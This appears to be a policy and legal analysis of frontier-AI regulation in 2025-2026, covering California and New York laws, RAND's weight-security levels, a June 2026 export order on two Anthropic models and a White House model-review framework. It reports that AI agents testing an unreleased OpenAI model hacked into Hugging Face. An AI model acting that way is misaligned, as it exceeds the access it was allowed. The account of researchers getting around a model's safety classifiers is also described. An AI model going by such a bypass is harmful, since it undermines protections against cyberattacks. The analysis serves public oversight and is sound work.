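Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, a narrower bill than the one Newsom had vetoed, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires companies with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework for their most advanced models and comply with it. One of the framework's ten subjects is cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law has no shutdown requirement and does not ban the release of a dangerous model.

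The law sets no minimum level of security. A company could comply by describing modest protections and maintaining them, but it must publish the description and cannot make materially false statements about its compliance. It may leave out details that would help an attacker if it explains what kind of information it removed and keeps the full version for five years. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that the company must update the framework at least once a year.

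Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to report any theft of weights within 72 hours. Under SB 53, theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company then has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a model's weights without the company having to tell the state, unless the theft met another part of the definition. This is a serious gap because the harm from stolen weights may come years later, and the company may never learn of it.

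The drafters defined more carefully what counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The total probably also includes the computing a model uses to write practice answers; BIS had left unclear whether that counted. The threshold is still ten times the European one. Epoch AI's speculative estimate places GPT-5 between the two.

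The legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million while it was considering the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01 per cent of revenue, while the European Commission could demand 3 per cent. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

#### New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes. She complained in a memorandum that the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

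The original bill applied to models that took over 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that lawmakers dropped the cost test to match California. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), lawmakers added the revenue test along with lower penalties and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Polk describes the central duty as requiring large developers to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, which would also fit SB 53.

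New York's law differs from California's mainly in enforcement. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules. The department might use that power to define good security for weights, which the California legislature left to the companies.

### RAND's five levels and the companies' promises

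All three laws leave open how secure a model's weights must be. Much of the vocabulary for answering this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. The paper lists 38 ways of stealing weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw, and cites real cases of most of them. It also defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

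| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | one person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | one skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading intelligence services | a hundred people, one year, up to $10 million |
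| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | a thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The RAND researchers' first recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and restricting the interfaces that can reach the weights. The highest security levels also require specialised hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model is running, and severe limits on network connections. The researchers concluded that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would take years and help from national security agencies.

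These levels describe outcomes, which makes them hard to verify. An auditor can check that a door has a guard, but cannot easily show that a hundred skilled attackers would fail over a year. The categories also assume human attackers, but as AI models become better at hacking, a small group may be able to mount the kind of operation RAND expected only from a state.

Anthropic made the most specific promises of 2025. On 22 May, nine days after BIS abandoned its rule, the company activated its "ASL-3" protections when it released Claude Opus 4. It aimed to stop theft by criminal groups and most insiders, but did not aim to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as state programmes and insiders working for them. It introduced more than a hundred security controls, including one requiring two people to authorise access to weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that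 held the weights, much as BIS had required of foreign data centres in January.

Google DeepMind tied its security goals to RAND's levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025. It recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. It said these measures would protect society only if other developers adopted them too. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI promised stronger security for any model whose abilities it rated "High". It had not yet worked out adequate controls for models rated "Critical", the top rating, and promised to halt further development of any such model until it had. OpenAI did not say which kinds of attacker its controls should defeat, so its promise would be harder for outsiders to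 assess than Google DeepMind's goals.

These policies were voluntary, and each company could rewrite its own. SB 53 made them somewhat more binding from January 2026, because a large developer violates state law if it fails to follow its published framework. The law may also give companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

### Transfers that a developer chooses to make

None of these duties would stop the laboratory from sending its weights to the company in Singapore. California's law addresses unauthorised transfers, and the laboratory's managers would have authorised this one. The law also counts making a model available to a third party for copying as a deployment, so if the model was new, the laboratory would have to publish a transparency report by the time it sent the file. It would not need the state's permission. New York's law takes the same approach.

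A European developer would have to encrypt the file on its way to Singapore and record the extra copy. The Code of Practice might also require it to ensure the recipient kept the weights safe. But the code covers how well a company guards a model and does not list countries or buyers barred from receiving it. Even a developer that reached SL5 could send its weights over a secure connection to a customer its own government distrusted.

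American sanctions and the older end-use rules still barred some of these deals, such as those with a Chinese military intelligence agency. For ordinary commercial buyers, ECCN 4E091 was the only American rule that made a transfer of weights depend on the buyer's country, and BIS was still not enforcing it in May 2026.

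## June 2026: the export order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide that evening. Lutnick relaxed the order two weeks later and withdrew it on 30 June. The order did not rely on the AI Diffusion Rule, which GAO had found to be still legally in effect a month before the letter. The two sides gave different accounts of how serious the danger was. Lawyers doubt that export law covers a customer who uses a model but never receives its weights.

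### The launch and the shutdown

Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In later litigation over the blacklisting, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), but an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in a separate case in September (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

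On 2 June Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model, which was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Anyone who fully defeated Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had something close to Mythos 5.

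On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around those safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

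According to the central sentence of the letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic had to obtain a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. The order covered a customer in Toronto, a Canadian visiting Chicago, and Anthropic's own engineers on work visas.

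Lutnick had not forbidden Americans to use the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser and by then co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, gave the administration's account on 13 June. He wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the bypass and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, the administration had then imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Sacks described the flaw as enabling "the operability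 of a cyber weapon", as quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

Other officials were harsher, and one accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Administration officials said the bypass gave access to the full cyberattack abilities of the more advanced model. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. In this view, a company that had publicly warned about Mythos should have paused when officials raised the alarm and settled the details afterwards.

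Anthropic described a much smaller problem on 12 June, saying the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It had never promised perfect safeguards. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that narrow failures were to be expected in every company's models, so a government that recalled models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

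Anthropic admitted in its later statement, but not in its first, that Fable 5 had in one case also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. It said the failure fell within the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

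These comparisons are the most specific evidence either side has published. If they are right, the reported results gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only what the researchers obtained. Officials who had known about the technique for less than a day could reasonably have worried that somebody might obtain more by developing it further. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She had received the report from Anthropic, but her judgement is still the closest thing to an outside review. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

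The accounts of Friday's phone calls are harder to reconcile. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. An official said the company had claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. The source said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Part of the disagreement may be over what counted as a refusal. If officials demanded an immediate withdrawal and Anthropic asked what the threat was, the officials might have taken the question as a refusal when the company meant it as a request for evidence.

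It is also unclear what the government had accepted before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Axios's source said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected.

The administration gave more than one reason for the order. Sacks wanted a fix from Anthropic. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. A fix from Anthropic could not have shortened that wait. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading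 the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

Officials may have feared foreign spies, wanted a repair and needed time all at once. But these reasons imply different conditions for ending the order, and Anthropic could meet only some of those conditions. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government has not published CAISI's assessment, so outsiders cannot tell what part it played in the decision.

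### From the shutdown to the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials online over the weekend and in person at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Three days later, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria. They requested answers by 26 June.

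On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington to have the order vacated, and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that giving a customer cloud access to a model does not release the model's technology, and that Lutnick had therefore exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also made a claim about the free flow of information.

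Legion faced obstacles apart from the merits. Congress has exempted most BIS decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger needs another route, such as arguing that officials acted entirely outside their powers. The government could also have argued that the letter never barred Legion's American staff and that Anthropic had chosen to cut them off. That argument would have been weaker for Legion's employees in Canada, whom the order did cover.

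Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. He wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The 12 June order still applied to everyone else, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic described the recipients as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

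Fable 5 also stayed under the order, so the model with fewer safeguards became available again first. This makes sense if the government was concerned about who had the capability. It could check a short list of organisations that ran power grids or defended networks, but it could not check the hundreds of millions of people who might use Fable 5, so it had to rely on that model's safeguards.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). His stated reason was a new BIS evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by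 the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). In public, he said that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Steptoe describes the return as conditional. Anthropic had agreed to look for weaknesses in its own security, work with officials on the timing and handling of later releases, and report misuse. Anthropic presented these as commitments, some of which continued work it already did with officials. It also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with computing power for testing and research. The passages of the withdrawal letter quoted in the news contain no such conditions, so it is doubtful that anyone could enforce them as export law.

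The government withdrew the order one week after Legion sued to have it vacated. Courts usually dismiss a case once the challenged order is gone, unless the government seems likely to do the same thing again. It is unclear how Legion's case ended, and no court is known to have ruled on whether Lutnick had the power to issue the order.

### The two powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on a statute and a regulation. The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The power suited a worldwide order because it covers technologies rather than particular foreign countries.

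The four House members asked whether Lutnick had completed the interagency review and public notice that they read § 4817(b)(2) as requiring before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler acknowledged in July that there had been no interagency review and told the committee that none was necessary. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments help BIS decide on licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter. That describes how BIS normally handles such letters, but it doesn't answer the House members if the statute sets a separate procedure for emerging technologies. Congress also told officials to consider how far a technology has developed abroad, and Anthropic's results with Kimi K2.7 suggest that a Chinese company already offered at least the ability described in the Amazon report.

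The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this finding a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using a rule about a few countries to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the choice odd and points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

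The government could reply that a licence requirement limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Portugal. But he could just as easily use a company in Delaware, and the order did not cover American companies. The risk of evasion is at least as good a reason to check customers' identity as it is to impose a ban based on nationality.

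BIS usually sends is-informed letters about a much narrower set of transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing a broader rule. Both powers Lutnick cited require an export, reexport or transfer of some item. The item is clear when a company ships machines, but if a model stays on its developer's servers, it is much less clear what the item is or when a customer receives it.

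### What did Anthropic export?

#### The weights

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights because they are "the actual technology item itself". The Commerce Department had also controlled weights in January 2025, though only on paper.

A control based on this theory would restrict the wrong people. If Lutnick had controlled only the weights of Fable 5, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let an Indian engineer work directly with them in San Francisco. It would not have needed one to answer a Brazilian bank's questions through the API, because the weights would never leave its servers. The control would not have affected the foreign customers whom officials worried about, but it would have cut off some of the employees needed to repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein also expected such a rule to make it very hard for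 American laboratories to recruit foreign researchers.

Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the Biden administration had generally exempted its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on American business. The staff exception in the AI Diffusion Rule followed the same approach. Lutnick's first letter instead expressly included deemed exports, and Anthropic's foreign employees had to wait two weeks for an exemption, which covered only Mythos 5.

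Lutnick could have used ECCN 4E091, which was still in the regulations. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both treat the entry as already rescinded, but Mayer Brown correctly describes it as unenforced. The Commerce Department did not explain why it did not use the entry, but there were probably several reasons. It would have had to enforce against one company a rule that it had publicly disowned and promised to repeal. It would also have had to show that the models passed the threshold for training operations, and to deal with the rule's exceptions for employees and for companies from partner countries. Even then, the order would not have reached API customers, because the entry covered only weights.

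#### The model as technology

Lutnick wrote of exporting the "Mythos or Fable models" and did not single out their weights. Mayer Brown thinks this may be the first time the Commerce Department has treated a model itself as controlled technology. The theory has some appeal, because officials feared what the complete system could do with its safeguards defeated, and a finished model is more than its weights. Congress defined technology broadly, as information "in tangible or intangible form" that is necessary for the development, production or use of an item. The EAR's definition also includes the word "models".

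That word is weak evidence, since it has been in the definition since at least 1996 and was not written with AI models in mind. The rest of the definition is a bigger obstacle. Information counts as technology because of its connection to some other item, as the drawings for a missile engine are technology for the engine. The EAR use the stricter word "required" where Congress wrote "necessary". Lutnick did not name any item whose development, production or use required Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He might have named cyberattack software, but hackers write such software without Fable 5, so he would have had trouble showing that the model was required.

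Even if a court accepted that a model is technology, it would still have to decide whether a customer who asks the model a question receives the model. Someone who phones an engineer for advice gets the advice, but not everything the engineer knows.

#### The answers

Some lawyers think that the answers a customer receives from a model can be exports. Rozenshtein writes that an answer arguably meets the definition of "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. On this reading, nobody has to show that the model revealed its weights, because the company releases the answer itself to the person who asked.

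Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes the fullest case, though it does not discuss the June order. Export rules apply to information because of its content, and a plan for a missile guidance system is equally dangerous whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying to bypass any safeguards. With help from a specialist in the State Department's arms export rules, it found that every model produced information likely to be controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything from the answers, so the test does not establish that the information was accurate.

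On this theory the exporter is the company that built the model and gives users access to it, since the foreign user is the recipient. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if the user had tricked the model. The exclusion for published information would often protect the company, because models are trained largely on public text. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and an answer written for one customer is not itself a publication.

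Complying with such a rule would be extremely difficult. An expert may need hours to decide whether a technical document is controlled, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can disguise. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada but be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Just Security therefore recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive fields, take account of what foreign models can already do, and not demand that safeguards never fail. For a laboratory's foreign staff, it suggests a plan like those universities and defence contractors already use, with logs, screening and training.

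The theory is too narrow to justify the June order, because most of what people ask a general-purpose model has nothing to do with controlled items. If a Canadian used Fable 5 to translate a letter and then to write an attack program, only the second answer could plausibly be an export of controlled technology. Lutnick restricted both uses and mentioned no particular outputs. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to justify the broad ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard essay adds that an answer the model has not yet written is at most something a user could obtain.

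#### Remote access

The Commerce Department needed remote access to count as an export because nearly all customers used the models that way. Mayer Brown concludes that the letter treated API access as a release. Tech Policy Press explains that, under this reasoning, giving someone the use of an AI capability becomes comparable to giving them controlled technical knowledge, even if both the model and the user are in the United States. A practical argument for this view is that an intelligence service looking for flaws in a foreign power grid may do as well by renting the model for a week as by owning a copy.

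The existing rules suggest that remote access to a model is not an export. A release has to reveal technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not one either. A Fable 5 customer sees even less, because the weights, architecture and code stay hidden. BIS also addressed cloud services in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, the agency consistently held that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter.

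The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use its access to distil the model, which would amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Officials could cite Anthropic's own frequent warnings that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories were distilling its models.

The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to object code, which BIS excludes from its definition of a deemed export even though a skilled programmer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat with Fable 5 should not count as a release just because distillation is possible. The comparison is imperfect because the exclusion is written for software, and BIS might insist that a model is technology. Distillation can also be cheap, as DeepSeek's use of R1 to improve V3 showed. But it takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so a limit on suspicious bulk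 use would fit the danger much better than a ban on all foreign users.

Treasury has gone further than Commerce by including some cloud-based services in its sanctions on Russia, so officials might argue that the government can forbid access to a computer service. The Harvard essay casts doubt on that argument because Treasury acts under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers transactions and dealings in property as well as exports, while Lutnick used a different statute. The emergency powers act also exempts informational materials, which Legion argued included Fable 5 and its answers.

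In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power, since the House would otherwise have had little need to grant it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes write a power into law to end an argument about whether it already exists, and a bill that has passed one chamber does not show what Congress meant in 2018. The bill does weaken any claim that BIS obviously had the power. It was still pending on 30 June, and it is unclear whether the Senate has acted on it since.

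Even if enacted, the Act would not by itself have made the June letter valid. BIS could restrict remote access to an item only if it had jurisdiction over the item and a valid reason to control it. For a model, that depends on the earlier arguments about weights and technology.

### What the withdrawal left open

From 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer either model to foreigners, but some of the order's restrictions on Mythos 5 continued by agreement. Anthropic announced that day that it had restored the model to a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government before extending access to other partners at home and abroad.

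Lutnick did not concede that his reading of the law was wrong. He wrote that a licence was "no longer" required, which implies that one had been, and he gave lower risk as the reason for the change. BIS could still send a similar letter to Anthropic or another developer. Kessler told Congress as much in July, saying companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary process. He also called the restrictions a step towards objective standards for reviewing advanced models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026).

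Other developers had little guidance in the meantime. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, but there was no published test for deciding which models those were. One person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". In an August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators were still complaining about the process, the lack of transparency and the strategic effect of the June order.

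Anthropic accepted government control in principle. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. On 12 June the company repeated that it supported such a power if a statute set a fair and transparent process for using it. Mayer Brown suggested a more modest improvement that needed no new statute. BIS could identify the technical features that made a model worrying and publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category, so that every developer could see which models were covered.

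A published threshold would also raise the question of whether open models above it could be released, which the letter did not raise because it named two closed models. McGuire could not see how the administration could allow anyone to release an open model as capable as Mythos if it took its June reasoning at face value. He guessed that developers of open models were about eight months from that level. Some of them were in China, where an is-informed letter from BIS would not stop them from publishing.

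## July to December 2026: government review without a published rule

After Lutnick withdrew his letter to Anthropic, the voluntary arrangement in Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 became the government's main way of dealing with new models. Officials worked out the details over the summer. The White House kept the text private and exempted open-weight models.

### The executive order of 2 June

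Most of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409; Federal Register, 2026) is about defence against cyberattacks. Trump told agencies to better protect government computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. In the section on new models, he gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to design a review framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The tests measure only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

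Under the order, a developer can ask officials whether its model is covered, give them access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The period was 90 days in an abandoned draft from May, according to Tom's Hardware. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although journalists usually describe them as ending with the public release. A developer following the order exactly might give officials a model on 1 September, release it to trusted partners such as banks and power companies from 1 October, and release it to the public later.

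Trump also appeared to rule out licensing, and a White House official later cited the order to Axios as proof that companies needed no permission. But the order states only that its section on models does not authorise a mandatory licence. It gives companies no rights they could enforce in court, and it leaves intact the powers agencies already have by statute. Lutnick claimed to be using one of those powers when he wrote to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the June export order a "stark contradiction" of Trump's promise. That is a fair criticism of the policy, although Lutnick did not breach the text.

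### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to make its GPT-5.6 models available to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. At the government's request, it released them only to selected partners, about 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news".

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relays a report that the administration would approve customers case by case. That report said the request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office, which wanted to give intelligence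 agencies time to identify threats. The German broadcaster DW reported that officials were worried that foreign militaries and intelligence services could use such models to find flaws in software.

After its own tests, OpenAI had not rated the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, "Critical" under its safety policy. Sol found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way of misusing a model, and gave this as one of its own reasons for a phased release. But it objected to making this kind of government access the long-term default, arguing that the arrangement kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

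The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, then examined the models while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light". The White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to the companies.

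By then Lee (2026) had drawn the opposite conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The official was probably right legally, since OpenAI is not known to have received an export order. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose both of its best models overnight, so it had good reason to treat a request almost as an instruction. A request also leaves a company with no formal decision to challenge in court.

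### What is known about the framework

Officials negotiated the framework with developers in July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the White House announced on 3 August that it had met its deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the text with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who spoke to reporters after that meeting.

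Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported a narrower definition based on cybersecurity and hacking benchmarks, which is closer to the executive order. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX.

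Officials from several agencies share the review, which can last up to 30 days. They asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves out the period when a company uses a new model internally. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when AI agents were working on security tests of an unreleased model (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A review in the last month before release would come too late to prevent an accident like that.

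During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. It could also mean government staff, because the executive order called for protection against disloyal insiders as a condition of the government's access. It is also unclear whether officials receive a copy of the weights or test the model remotely. If they receive a copy, they have to protect it as well as the developer does, or the review will make the weights easier to steal.

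The largest gap is that the order sets no consequence if officials decide a model is dangerous, and none appears in press accounts of the framework. The developer might fix the model, delay it, limit its customers or release it anyway. If the developer released it anyway, the Commerce Department could send another is-informed letter, as Kessler had hinted to Congress in July. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns afterwards.

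The tests and the threshold for coverage are classified under the order, but the framework is not. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share something with everyone just because it was unclassified. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the framework was withheld for national security, to avoid outside comment, or for some other reason. Security is not a very convincing reason for withholding the whole text, since officials had already discussed it with a large group of companies.

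The advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom of information law and sued to get it. The government soon released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), who had seen them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

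### The exemption for open weights

Developers of open-weight models do not have to take part. Ramkumar and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describe this as an exemption for models made by American companies. According to Axios, the framework also states that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

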